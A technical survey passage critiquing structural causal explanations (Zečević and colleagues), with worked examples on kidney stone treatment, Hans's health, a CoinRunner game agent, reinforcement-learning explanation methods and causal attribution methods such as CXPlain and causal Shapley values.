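The puncture group had easier cases, which gave it a ten-point advantage in recovery rate and hid the procedure's own five-point disadvantage. If doctors had given everybody the puncture procedure, about 78 per cent would have recovered, compared with about 83 per cent if everybody had had open surgery. The observed rates were the reverse, at about 83 per cent for the puncture procedure and 78 per cent for open surgery.

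When the model includes stone size, the sign rule counts the puncture procedure as a reason why a patient did not recover. For a patient with a large stone, the full answer is that he did not recover mostly because his stone was large, and also because he had the puncture procedure, which he had *although* his stone was large.

The "although" that Zečević and colleagues print instead can be correct in the nine-question test, where their reference answers use only the word "treatment". If "treatment" means open surgery, its effect on recovery is positive, so "although he got treatment" is correct. Their other reference answer, that Kurt got treatment because of his bad pre-conditions, is also correct, since large stones led to open surgery. If "treatment" means the puncture procedure, both answers are wrong. Nobody can check a sentence about a yes-or-no variable until "no" is defined.

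Without stone size, the only coefficient left is +5, which turns the "because" into an "although". Data from more patients would make this estimate more precise, but it would stay at +5. The error comes from assuming that the noise terms are independent. Stone size is now part of the noise for both treatment and recovery, so the two noise terms are correlated.

The program can add the "unknown reason" that Zečević and colleagues suggest for such models only if it has information that a common cause is missing. Some learning algorithms, such as FCI, search for signs of hidden common causes, but they too return only a class of graphs. A data set with only treatment and recovery gives them almost no evidence to use, because the two are associated whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

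Recording the stone size does not fully solve the problem for a learner either. In the correct graph, stone size affects treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery, so every pair of variables is connected. Such a graph implies no independence between variables, so all six possible orderings of the variables fit the data equally well. NOTEARS returned a graph in which Kurt's treatment causes his bad pre-conditions. A doctor can rule this out because the stone was there before the operation, but the learner's data did not include time.

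## Using explanations to correct a model, and what people were asked

A doctor who reads in a program's explanation that an operation caused a patient's kidney stone knows that the program has reversed cause and effect. Explanatory interactive learning lets people feed such knowledge back to the program. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed it for classifiers, which sort texts or images into categories. An interactive learner queries a person about examples, but the person usually can't see the reasons behind its queries and predictions. Teso and Kersting added an explanation to each query. In experiments with text and images and in a user study, they found that this could improve predictions, explanations and trust.

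A learner can be right for a bad reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The explanations matter because people who see only correct answers can't tell that there is a bad reason to object to.

In the causal variant, the program learns a causal graph instead of a classifier. It answers a why-question from the graph, and an expert who disagrees corrects the answer. The program then refits the graph with a penalty for contradicting the correction. For example, if the program answers that the Matterhorn is high because it is cold, the expert replies that the mountain is cold because it is high, and the penalty favours graphs in which altitude affects temperature.

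In *Structural Causal Interpretation Theorem*, the first version of their paper, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) criticise explanatory interactive learning for relying too heavily on explanations from experts. They present the explanations their program generates as a way to avoid this. But the program can only report what is in its graph, which may be wrong, so the corrections still have to come from somewhere else.

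A loop like this can also please its users without improving the model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) studied 94 people over three rounds of a task. Participants rated the system as more accurate in the third round than in the first, but the round accounted for only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in ratings. The level of feedback had no significant effect on how relevant they found the explanations.

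These ratings measure impressions, and an impression that a graph learner is making progress could be badly wrong. The penalty pulls the program's explanations towards the expert's, so an expert with a mistaken belief would think the explanations were improving while the graph got worse.

### Turning an objection into a penalty

Let $L(D, H)$ be the error that a graph learner normally minimises, where $D$ is the data and $H$ the matrix of coefficients. Somebody has supplied explanations $I_1, \dots, I_n$ for the questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$. Zečević and colleagues propose minimising

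$$L(D, H) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert E(Q_i, H, D) - I_i \big\rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the recursion that produces an SCE. The second term is the average squared difference between the codes of the learner's explanations and those of the supplied ones.

The formula doesn't specify how to compare explanations of different lengths. The simplest solution is to reserve three digits for every possible arrow and set them to zero if the arrow is absent. The table applies this to the arrow from food habits to health. Hans's food score is above average and his health is below average, so the learner's code depends only on the sign it gives the arrow. The last two columns show the squared difference from two things an expert might say, ignoring "mostly".

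| Learner's graph | Code | Expert: "although he eats well" (0, 1, 0) | Expert: "because he eats badly" (−1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food improves health | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| No arrow | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Good food harms health | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 |

The first expert's answer works as intended. The penalty is 0 if the arrow is correct, 1 if it is missing, and 2 if it has the wrong sign.

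The second expert may be just as knowledgeable as the first. Suppose she compares Hans's food score of 75 with the 85 she recommends to her patients, while the program compares it with the average of 68.3. Her statement is true by her standard, and it implies that good food improves health. But the graph without an arrow has the lowest penalty in her column, so her statement pushes the learner to delete a correct arrow. To prevent this, the program would have to tell her which average it uses, or ask her only about the direction of the effect.

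She would also have to give a complete answer. A doctor may be sure that poor mobility doesn't make people old but unable to say what else belongs in the explanation. The program could accept such partial objections if it compared only the digits she had commented on.

The penalty is also hard to minimise. NOTEARS and similar learners adjust their coefficients by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each coefficient affects the error. The rules of the SCE method provide no useful gradient, because small changes in a coefficient almost never affect the penalty. For example, Hans's age gets the same "because" whether its coefficient is −0.2 or −0.1, and the verdict jumps to "although" once the coefficient becomes positive.

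Zečević and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the recursion. The network's output changes gradually with the coefficients, so it has a gradient, and the network replaces $E$ in the formula during training. However, the learner may find coefficients for which the network produces the expert's explanation but the real recursion does not. Running the real recursion on the finished graph would reveal this.

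(Anyone who implements the 2021 pseudocode should know that it calculates the disagreement between the explanations but passes only the ordinary error $L$ to the step that updates the learner. Taken literally, it would ignore the expert.)

### What the training experiment tested

To train the imitating network, Zečević and colleagues generated 70 random linear SCMs and used a graph learner to infer 70 more graphs. They asked 50 questions about each of the 140 graphs, which gave 7,000 explanations. Including inferred graphs presumably helped the network handle the graphs it would be given in use, some of which would be wrong.

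They then ran NOTEARS with and without the penalty, giving it ten samples per graph. Ten samples contain little information. If two normally distributed variables have a true correlation of 0.3, they will appear negatively correlated in nearly one in five data sets of this size.

With the penalty, NOTEARS inferred significantly fewer false links. Zečević and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Their plot covers all the graphs but highlights the one that improved most, so the highlighted result doesn't show the typical gain. In June 2022 they also noted lower confidence in the inferred links.

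The two effects could be connected. The program converts a coefficient $w$ into a link strength of $|\tanh(w)|$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the coefficient is small. If the penalty shrank all coefficients, it would remove some true links along with the false ones and make the remaining links look less certain. Counting the missed links would show whether the graphs improved or only became sparser.

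The more serious limitation is that the explanations were generated from known models, so they contained part of the answer. The full recursive answer to "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" covers all four arrows in his graph. Combined with the data, each "because" or "although" also reveals the sign of its arrow, since that sign is the only unknown in the sign rule. One explanation can therefore reveal everything about a graph except the sizes of the effects. NOTEARS without the penalty had to infer all of this from ten samples.

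The experiment shows that the penalty can transfer information from explanations to a graph, which was not obvious because the information has to pass through an imitating network. It doesn't show that explanations supply the information better than a plain list of known arrows and signs. Testing that would require giving the same facts to a second copy of the learner as constraints. The experiment also doesn't show that experts could supply explanations of this quality, since the ones it used had no mistakes, gaps or private standards of comparison.

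Zečević and colleagues conjecture that the penalty always brings the learner's matrix closer to the true one. They offer no proof and say only that their evidence supports it. The conjecture can't hold without restrictions, because a learner that has already found the true matrix can't get any closer to it. The penalty also drops to zero once the arrows, their signs and the ranking for "mostly" are right, even if the coefficients are still inaccurate. The penalty should help most when data are scarce, which is the case they tested.

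In their 2026 paper on CAT, Zečević and colleagues again investigate explanations as a regulariser (a penalty of this kind) for graph learning.

### Twenty-two people draw causal links

In their 2021 paper, Zečević and colleagues also asked where correct explanations might come from if nobody knows the true model. They gave 22 people the four examples from their test of graph learners: altitude and temperature, Hans's health, a car's remaining mileage, and recovery from an illness. Each example had between two and four variables. For each pair of variables, participants indicated whether one affected the other and in which direction. If a variable had several causes, participants also ranked the causes by strength. The variables appeared one after another in random order, so that their position on the page would not suggest an arrow. Participants saw no data and relied on their own experience.

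The researchers combined the answers in two ways. They took the graph that the most people had drawn, and they also built a graph from the most common answer for each pair of variables.

Both methods have weaknesses. Four variables can form 543 different graphs without cycles, so the most common graph among 22 people may have only a few supporters. Voting link by link uses everybody's answers but can produce a graph that nobody drew, and even one with a cycle. Suppose three people each put diet, health and mobility in a causal order, with every variable affecting the later ones:

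- diet, health, mobility;
- health, mobility, diet;
- mobility, diet, health.

Two of the three people say that diet affects health, two say that health affects mobility, and two say that mobility affects diet. Each person's graph has no cycles, but combining the graphs by majority vote produces one, so the SCE program would never finish explaining the result.

When the researchers ran the SCE program on the combined graphs, the explanations were identical or nearly identical to the reference answers. The explanations from NOTEARS were clearly worse. Zečević and colleagues see this as a victory of humans over algorithms.

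The comparison favored the participants, however, because they knew the variables' names. They could draw on everyday knowledge that altitude affects temperature, whereas NOTEARS had only two columns of numbers. Without the names, the participants would have had no basis for their answers. For the two synthetic examples, health and mileage, researchers had written the equations behind the reference graph, so agreement with it shows that the participants and the researchers share the same common sense.

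The recovery example is more revealing because none of the 22 participants drew a link from a patient's pre-condition to the treatment, even though doctors in the kidney stone data chose the treatment partly by the size of the stone. In the nine-question test, CGNN produced the correct answer that Kurt got treatment because of his bad pre-conditions. No participant's graph could have led to this answer.

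This omission hardly affects the explanation of why Kurt did not recover. The program leaves out arrows between two causes of the same variable, so it produces the same sentence with or without the missing link. The graphs were therefore less similar than the match between the participants' explanations and the reference answers suggests.

The missing link also matters in practice, because someone who believes that stone size doesn't influence treatment will see no need to compare patients with stones of similar size. They will then prefer the puncture procedure because of the misleading overall recovery rates.

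A different way of asking might have produced different links. *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, by Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, compares two ways of getting people to describe the causal structure of common artefacts. One method is to ask a series of counterfactual questions about narrow, local relations. A question like "Would this patient have had the same treatment if his stone had been smaller?" might have reminded some participants that doctors choose treatments for a reason.

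The wording also affects whether people report direct or indirect causes. If we ask whether a younger Hans would move better, most people will probably say yes, and some will draw an arrow from age to mobility. In the reference graph, age affects mobility only through health and diet. To find out whether someone believes in a direct effect, we would have to ask about a younger Hans whose health was just as bad.

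The study never asked its 22 participants whether the explanations helped them. They drew links and ranked causes, and the program generated the "human" explanations in the results from their graphs. The study therefore provides no evidence that people find these sentences clear, would explain things this way themselves, or could use them to find a wrong arrow. A direct test would give people a faulty graph, either as a drawing or as a set of SCEs, and count how many errors they found.

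The paper on CAT also includes a user study, which Zečević and colleagues say examines how well CAT's explanations align with human causal judgments in everyday domains. Alignment doesn't establish usefulness, since people can agree with an explanation that tells them nothing new, and this is especially likely in everyday domains.

### Are mental models SCMs?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which lets them predict what will happen. Zečević and colleagues based the study on the hypothesis that an SCM can formally capture the parts of a mental model that encode causal relationships. They argue that people know both that health affects mobility and that some influences are stronger than others. For example, an average car accident reduces someone's mobility more than an average workout improves it.

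If mental models are SCMs, we can measure how far apart two people's beliefs are. For two linear SCMs with the same variables, coefficients $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, and noise distributions $P$ and $P'$, the proposed distance is

$$d = \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\alpha_{j \to i} - \alpha'_{j \to i}\big| + q(P, P')$$

The first term adds up the differences between the coefficients, counting a missing arrow as zero. The second term, $q$, is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

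The 2021 paper defines this distance for all SCMs of the same size, but it works properly only for linear ones. A distance should be zero only between identical models. If $X$ is symmetrically distributed around zero, its effect on $Y$ has an average slope of zero both in $Y := X^2 + U$ and in $Y := U$, where $X$ has no effect. If average slopes replace the coefficients, the distance between these two models is therefore zero. This can't happen with linear models, because the coefficient fully describes the effect.

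Even for linear models, a small distance does not guarantee similar explanations. Suppose the true coefficients in the equation for health are those from the simulation of Hans, −0.2 for age and 0.6 for food habits. One doctor overestimates both effects, at −0.4 and 0.9. Another has the right value for food habits but thinks that age improves health by 0.1 per year. If they are right about everything else, the first doctor's distance from the truth is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the second's is 0.3, so the second is closer. But the first doctor's model gives exactly the right explanation of Hans's bad health, while the second's gives the explanation that his health is bad although he is old.

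The distance depends on units, as the mostly-rule does. If age is measured in months instead of years, the second doctor's distance falls from 0.3 to 0.025. Comparing people's beliefs by their explanations would avoid both problems, at least if the comparison left out "mostly".

Zečević and colleagues use the distance to argue for collecting many people's models. They reason that most individual models will be wrong, but that the more models we have, the more likely their overlap is to agree with part of the truth. That is reasonable if people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not if they make the same ones. All 22 participants left out the link from pre-condition to treatment. Asking another 200 people like them would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain, and asking a few surgeons would have been more useful.

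The researchers say that their results support the hypothesis, but the study could hardly have contradicted it. Participants could answer only by drawing links and ranking causes, so their answers would resemble a causal graph whatever they believed. For instance, someone may think that poor health leads to a poor diet, which in turn makes their health worse. An acyclic graph over these two variables cannot represent that belief, and a task in which participants draw one arrow per pair would not reveal it.

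A better test would use the graphs to make predictions. If the only path from age to mobility in a participant's graph runs through health, the participant should say that 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds in equally good health move equally well on average. It would count against the hypothesis if participants regularly contradicted their own graphs, while consistent answers would be some evidence that the graphs describe how people reason and not only how they fill in a questionnaire.

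## Explanations over time and of an agent's actions

A graph without cycles can represent the loop between poor health and poor diet if each variable has a date, because last year's health can then affect this year's diet, which affects this year's health. Rödling and colleagues reworked the SCE method to use dated variables, then used it to explain the moves of a player in a simple video game.

### Causes with dates

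In the temporal version, the reference value has a date too, so the program compares Hans's health in a given year with the average for that year. The test data contain 10,000 simulated patients, each followed for 50 yearly steps. (The patients start at ages 30 to 80, so taken literally they are 79 to 129 at the last step.) Since 60 per cent of each value carries over from the year before, the equations for Hans become

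$$\text{food}_t = 0.6\,\text{food}_{t-1} + 0.2\,\text{age}_t$$

$$\text{health}_t = 0.6\,\text{health}_{t-1} - 0.08\,\text{age}_t + 0.24\,\text{food}_t$$

$$\text{mobility}_t = 0.6\,\text{mobility}_{t-1} + 0.2\,\text{health}_t$$

plus noise. Each variable has gained a parent, namely its own value a year earlier.

The recursion changes accordingly. Let $S$ be the set of parents that the user wants to consider and $D$ the set of dated variables already in the answer. In simplified notation, the explanation of $X_t$ at depth $j$ is

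$$E(X_t, j) = \Big(\bigoplus_{Z \in S} V(Z \to X_t),\ \bigoplus_{Z \in S \setminus D} E(Z, j+1)\Big)$$

The program skips the second half once $j$ reaches a limit $K$. Without a limit, it would trace Hans's health back to the first record. The program produces an explanation tree, with the variable being explained at the root, its causes on the first branches, and their causes further out. It writes one sentence per variable instead of nesting clauses.

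This formula also lets the temporal answer say that Hans eats well because he is old, which the static answer left out. Because $D$ appears only in the second half, the program doesn't explain Hans's age twice, but it can still name his age as a cause wherever it is one.

In all three equations the largest coefficient is 0.6, so "mostly" always goes to last year's value. "Hans moves badly mostly because he moved badly last year" is true but only postpones the question. Substituting the mobility equation into itself twice shows what lies behind it:

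$$\text{mobility}_t = 0.2\,(\text{health}_t + 0.6\,\text{health}_{t-1} + 0.36\,\text{health}_{t-2}) + 0.216\,\text{mobility}_{t-3}$$

If Hans's health has been equally bad for many years, his health over the last three years accounts for 78 per cent of his mobility deficit. An answer that goes back three years is therefore reasonable, but a slower process would need a deeper tree.

Users can also drop weak parents, either by setting a threshold for the absolute coefficient or by keeping only the $n$ largest. (The printed definition takes the union of these selections with the set of all parents, which would drop nothing, so the three are evidently meant as alternatives.) For Hans's health, both a threshold of 0.1 and keeping the top two parents remove his age, whose coefficient is −0.08. Yet with the values from the table of three people, his age lowers this year's health by 3.1 points, while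 his diet, which is kept, raises it by only 1.6. Pruning by coefficient depends on units, as the mostly-rule does, and it can remove a cause from the explanation altogether.

### Merging years into one sentence

A tree covering several years repeats itself. To shorten the answer, the program merges consecutive years in which a variable's causes have the same codes. In the example from Rödling and colleagues, Hans's health has "consistently been below average" for two years, mostly because it was low the year before and because of his high age, despite his good nutrition.

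The explanations of his nutrition in the two years don't merge. This year it is good because of his age and because it was good last year. Last year it was good because of his age, *although* it had been poor the year before. The equations are the same in both years, so the influences on his diet have not changed, though a reader might conclude that they had. Last year's explanation contains "although" instead of "because" since random noise had pushed his food score below the average two years ago.

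For very noisy data, Rödling and colleagues suggest bridging such interruptions by letting the program overwrite the codes of the year that differs, so that its explanation matches those of the neighbouring years. This makes the text easier to read, but the word "consistently" is then false for that year. The text could say "in most years" instead, which is just as short.

Merging also hides trends because the codes don't record magnitudes. A patient whose health falls from slightly below average to far below it over ten years can get the same explanation as one whose health has been stable.

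### Switching models and looking forward

Some causal effects change direction. Rödling and colleagues imagine that people eat worse as they approach 25, because of alcohol and junk food, and better after that. Their program can hold several SCMs and select one by context, here the person's age. This partly solves the problem of effects that have no single sign. If a medicine helps one recognisable group of patients and harms another, separate models can give each group the right "because" or "although", but someone still has to know what distinguishes the groups.

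The explanations so far are retrospective, because they go from a variable to its parents. The program can also give what Rödling and colleagues call anticipative explanations, which go from a variable to its effects. They introduced these for behaviour, since people often explain an action by what it will bring about. If the effects have not happened yet, the program has no values for them to compare with an average, so it reports only the sign of each coefficient, as "has a positive effect on" or "has a negative effect on".

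An effect explains an action only if the agent acted in order to produce it. The coefficients don't show which effects the agent intended. Running to catch a train has a positive effect on both arriving on time and sweating, and an anticipative explanation lists both without distinguishing the goal from the side effect.

### Five hundred runs of a grid game

In the game CoinRunner, a player moves around a grid towards a goal. The player starts with 20 points and loses one per second. A coin adds 5 points. Running into the enemy adds 9 points if the player has already picked up a power-up, and otherwise ends the game with a score of −20.

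Rödling and colleagues programmed a "Killer" agent that first fetches the power-up, then attacks the enemy, then heads for the goal. They made it deviate occasionally and recorded 500 runs frame by frame. They divided the frames into three contexts: power-up and enemy both present, only the enemy present, and neither present. For each run and context, they estimated a graph in three ways:

- Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero;
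- VARLiNGAM, which extends a method for data with non-normal noise to time series;
- Granger tests, which check whether one variable's past improves predictions of another.

They averaged the graphs from all the runs. The table shows the resulting answers to why the player, Mario, ran into the enemy.

| | Reasons in the previous frame | Effect on score | Effect on killing the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
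| Lasso | because he was targeting the enemy (0.056) | +4.338 | +0.483 |
| VARLiNGAM | mostly because he was targeting the enemy (0.059), because he was not yet colliding with it (−0.02), because it existed (0.015), although he did not hit the coin (0.014) | +4.331 | not listed |
| Granger | because he was targeting the enemy (0.04) | +4.458 | +0.486 |

The main reason is the same in all three answers, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share most of their assumptions. Each used a linear model of how one frame depends on the frame before, and none allowed effects within a frame. VARLiNGAM's answer also includes a positive effect of hitting the enemy on the existence of the power-up, which the game's rules would not explain.

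The coefficients for targeting look tiny because each describes a single frame. If Mario heads for the enemy for 18 frames and hits it after the last one, the coefficient is about 1/18, or 0.056, even if heading for the enemy always ends in a collision. A threshold of 0.06 would remove this reason from all three answers.

The forward effects are also puzzling. By the rules, hitting the enemy with a power-up kills it and earns 9 points, but the estimated effects on both the score and the kill are about half that size. Averaging could explain this if about half of the individual graphs lacked these arrows.

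Looking only one frame ahead can also reverse the apparent purpose of an action. For Mario's targeting of the enemy, the Lasso and Granger explanations both include a *negative* effect on killing it. The kill comes two frames after the targeting, following the collision. Multiplying the Lasso coefficients along that path gives 0.056 × 0.483, or about +0.03, so a forward-looking tree with one more level could have included this positive effect.

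The correct answer, known from the agent's program, is that Mario targets the enemy because the power-up is gone and the enemy is still there. But these conditions also define the context, so they barely vary within it, and a regression can't learn much about their effects. Lasso does list the missing power-up as a reason, perhaps because Rödling and colleagues included some frames from the margins of each context, but its main reason is that Mario was already targeting the enemy one frame earlier. Most of the agent's decision rule is contained in the division into contexts, which the researchers made by hand, knowing the rule.

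Rödling and colleagues assume "for the moment" that these graphs are causal. They report no accuracy score and no test with users, though a known program would have made it easy to count how often the answers named the right conditions. Zečević and colleagues give similar evidence for the temporal part of CAT. They relax the static theory's assumptions to cover time and agents' actions, and illustrate the result with examples from forecasting and a simple video game.

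### Explaining the game instead of the player

A causal model can describe an agent's environment without describing the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach to agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. In its action influence model, each arrow is associated with an action. For example, in the strategy game StarCraft II, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots only when the agent builds a depot. Experts draw the graph, and the program learns the equations from the agent's experience.

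The program explains an action by following the arrows from that action to the rewards. Its answer to why the agent didn't build barracks is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it leads to more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. Unlike Mario's one-frame list, this explanation extends to a goal that the agent was trained to pursue.

But "more desirable" is an assumption about the agent. If the agent built depots only because of a quirk of its training, the path from depots to rewards would still exist and the program would give the same justification. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the arrows as relationships in the agent's *knowledge* of the world. This claim is stronger than the method supports, because the experts supplied the arrows and an agent of this kind can learn which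 actions lead to rewards without learning why.

Madumal and colleagues checked whether their models predict what agents do. A simple rule based on the learned equations correctly predicted the next action 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57 per cent for a simulated walking robot.

The explanations were also tested on 120 people, who watched clips of the game and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a participant who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

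| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Causal, short version | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The short causal explanations were significantly better than the two non-causal conditions, but the detailed ones were not. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly. The work on SCEs lacks this kind of test, which measures what people can do after reading an explanation.

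In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that action influence models are poorly suited to games with many units. Attacking units can only attack, so a viewer learns nothing new from an arrow that runs from them to the enemy's base. Their method learns a graph over quantities that experts choose, such as the number of barracks or workers. It estimates the effect of each quantity on the next change in each of the others, and draws an arrow if the effect has the same sign in nearly all situations. The strength of an arrow can change from moment to moment, unlike the single coefficient in an SCE.

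In a test with eight experienced players, all eight predictions made with these graphs were correct, compared with four of eight made with feature scores and a view of earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. They also say that the graphs are stand-ins for the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. This limit also applies to the graphs of Mario's runs.

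### Explaining the decision itself

For an agent that plans by solving equations, the calculation can itself serve as the causal model. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, apply this idea to planners that compute the value of each state $s$ as

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $T$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, $R$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected value. To find out whether a reward caused a decision, the program changes the reward, recomputes the plan and checks whether the decision changes. It applies Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause and scores each cause's responsibility for the decision.

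In one of their examples, a robot turns left at a junction in two versions of the same task. In the first, the robot loses a point for a repair, and the reward at one of the goals is among the causes of the turn. In the second, it gains two points for a repair, and that reward is no longer a cause, because the robot plans to repair itself over and over and never reach the goal. The turn looks the same in both versions, so a model of that move alone could not reveal the difference. The model of the planner's calculation exposes the badly specified objective before the robot has acted on it.

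This works only if the agent actually makes its decisions by solving these equations, and the method is exact only for plans with a limited number of steps. For a trained agent without such a planner, a program can still vary the features of a situation and record when the action changes. That shows how the decision depends on the situation, but not how the agent reached it.

Nashed and colleagues (2023), in a summary under the same title, report that 189 people ranked explanations of a simulated car's actions and preferred the causal ones to those from older methods. In one case, the explanation from an older method was that the car moved to the right lane because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. Participants only ranked the explanations by preference and did not have to predict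 anything, so the result is weaker evidence about understanding than that of the StarCraft study.

### Running the agent again

Researchers who can rerun an agent don't need to estimate how it would have reacted. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) let a language model query a driving simulator. The model can remove a car or force one to turn, observe how the other cars respond under their actual control programs, and then write an explanation. In one scenario, a car changed lanes as another merged into its path. With the merging car removed, the first car had nothing to avoid, which directly supports the explanation that it changed lanes because of the merge.

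For all five language models tested, explanations written with the simulator scored 0.23 to 0.64 points higher for correctness, on a five-point scale, than those written without it. However, the judge was another language model, and Gyevnár and colleagues used its scores to select the best explanation from each series of rounds. Their method therefore had several attempts, while the baseline had one. The judge's success at predicting the cars' next action fell for three of the five models.

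Other work searches for a situation in which the agent would have done what the user expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a model that runs backwards and generates an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen the user's action. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved participants' ability to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. They are useful to people who can't retrain the agent but can change its environment, for example by moving an obstacle.

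Agents built on language models can be studied in similar ways. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides the record of an agent's work into parts, such as the user's request, a retrieved document or an earlier reasoning step, and attributes an action to those parts. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a single run as an SCM, changes one step and reruns the agent from that point.

Because a language model's choices are partly random, a single rerun is weak evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore reports a distribution of outcomes, and it includes an intervention that resamples the same decision without changing anything. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file after reading a misleading document. The document may seem a plausible cause, but if the agent deletes the file in 40 per cent of reruns with the document and 38 per cent without it, the document explains very little.

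## Comparison with methods that score a predictor's inputs

An attribution method gives each input of a predictive model a score for its importance to one prediction. Researchers have compared SCEs with CXPlain, causal Shapley values and LEWIS, three attribution methods presented as causal. All three start from a trained predictor, which the SCE program doesn't use.

To see what they compute, suppose a predictor has learned the health equation from the simulation exactly:

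$$f(\text{age}, \text{food}) = 27.3 - 0.2 \cdot \text{age} + 0.6 \cdot \text{food}$$

The constant is the average noise of the three people in the table. The predictor gives 60 for somebody of average age and diet, and 56.3 for Hans, whose actual score is 35. The prediction for him is 3.7 points below average, which is the sum of the contributions found earlier (−7.7 from his age and +4.0 from his food habits).

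### CXPlain: how much worse the prediction gets

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, hide one input at a time and measure how much the predictor's error grows. They suggest replacing the hidden input with zero or with its average. If $L$ is the error and $y$ the true outcome, the score of input $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = L\big(y, f(X \setminus \{i\})\big) - L\big(y, f(X)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}$$

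The table applies this to Hans, using averages for the hidden inputs and squared errors.

| Hidden input | Predicted health | Squared error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 452 | |
| Age | 64.0 | 841 | +389 |
| Food habits | 52.3 | 298 | −154 |

Hiding his good diet makes the prediction *better*, because Hans is much less healthy than his diet suggests. Dividing by the sum gives 1.66 for age and −0.66 for food habits, although Schwab and Karlen state that the scores lie between 0 and 1. Their training objective compares probability distributions, so a program has to remove negative scores first. The minus sign happens to match the "although" in the SCE here, but this is not reliable, because hiding an input could not have reduced the error if the predictor had got Hans's health exactly right.

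Computing these scores requires the true outcome. To score cases whose outcome is still unknown, Schwab and Karlen train a second model, usually a neural network, to estimate the scores from the inputs alone. They also train several such networks on random resamples of the data and use the spread of their estimates to measure uncertainty.

CXPlain's definition of "causal" comes from the economist Clive Granger, who counted one variable as a cause of another if leaving it out makes predictions of the other worse. His definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that causes come before effects. Schwab and Karlen argue that both assumptions hold for a predictor, since its output depends only on its inputs and comes after them. Their defence is reasonable but covers only the step from the inputs to the prediction.

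The difference from Pearl's sense of "cause" came up in the published reviews of *CXPlain* (NeurIPS, 2019). One reviewer was disappointed to find "deep in Section 3" that the method did not use structural equations. Another quoted the author response, which said that the aim was not to estimate "what would happen if a particular feature's value changed". The first reviewer also objected that hiding inputs one by one amounts to assuming that their contributions add up. For example, if a predictor flags a patient when either of two tests is positive, and both are, hiding one test changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

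### Causal Shapley values: sharing out a prediction

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is its Shapley value, which averages over all possible orders, as in the outlier example. Here each step sets one input to the person's value. The expected prediction after setting a group of inputs $S$ is

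$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The do-operator makes the method causal in Pearl's sense, because setting an input also changes the inputs that depend on it.

Hans's age and food score can be set in two orders. If we set his age to 80 first, the model gives an expected food score of 87.7, and the predicted health rises by 3.9 points. Setting his food score to its real value of 75 then lowers it by 7.6. If we set his food score first, the prediction rises by 4.0, and setting his age then lowers it by 7.7. Averaging the two orders gives −1.9 for age and −1.8 for food score.

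| | Age: direct | Age: through diet | Age: total | Food habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | −7.7 | 0 | −7.7 | +4.0 |
| Causal, average of both orders | −7.7 | +5.8 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Causal, causes always first | −7.7 | +11.6 | +3.9 | −7.6 |

Every row adds up to −3.7. The marginal version ignores relations between the inputs, so for a linear predictor it gives the contributions that the sign rule uses. The last row is the asymmetric version, which allows only orders in which causes come before their effects.

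Hans's diet helps him in the first row and harms him in the other two. His food score of 75 is above the average of the three people but far below the 87.7 that the model predicts for his age. The relevant comparison depends on the question, as does the choice of reference group for an SCE. An SCE makes the first comparison unless the user changes the population.

Heskes and colleagues use a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington to show why causal Shapley values can be useful. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and 6,200 for a day in December, both at roughly 13 degrees. Marginal Shapley values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

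Heskes and colleagues report a serious objection to using the do-operator in this way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that an algorithm's inputs are distinct from the features of the world they describe. We can type 80 into the age field without changing the number in the food field. So the marginal values are the right ones for explaining the algorithm. The causal values explain how a prediction would change if the person changed, which depends on both the predictor and the world.

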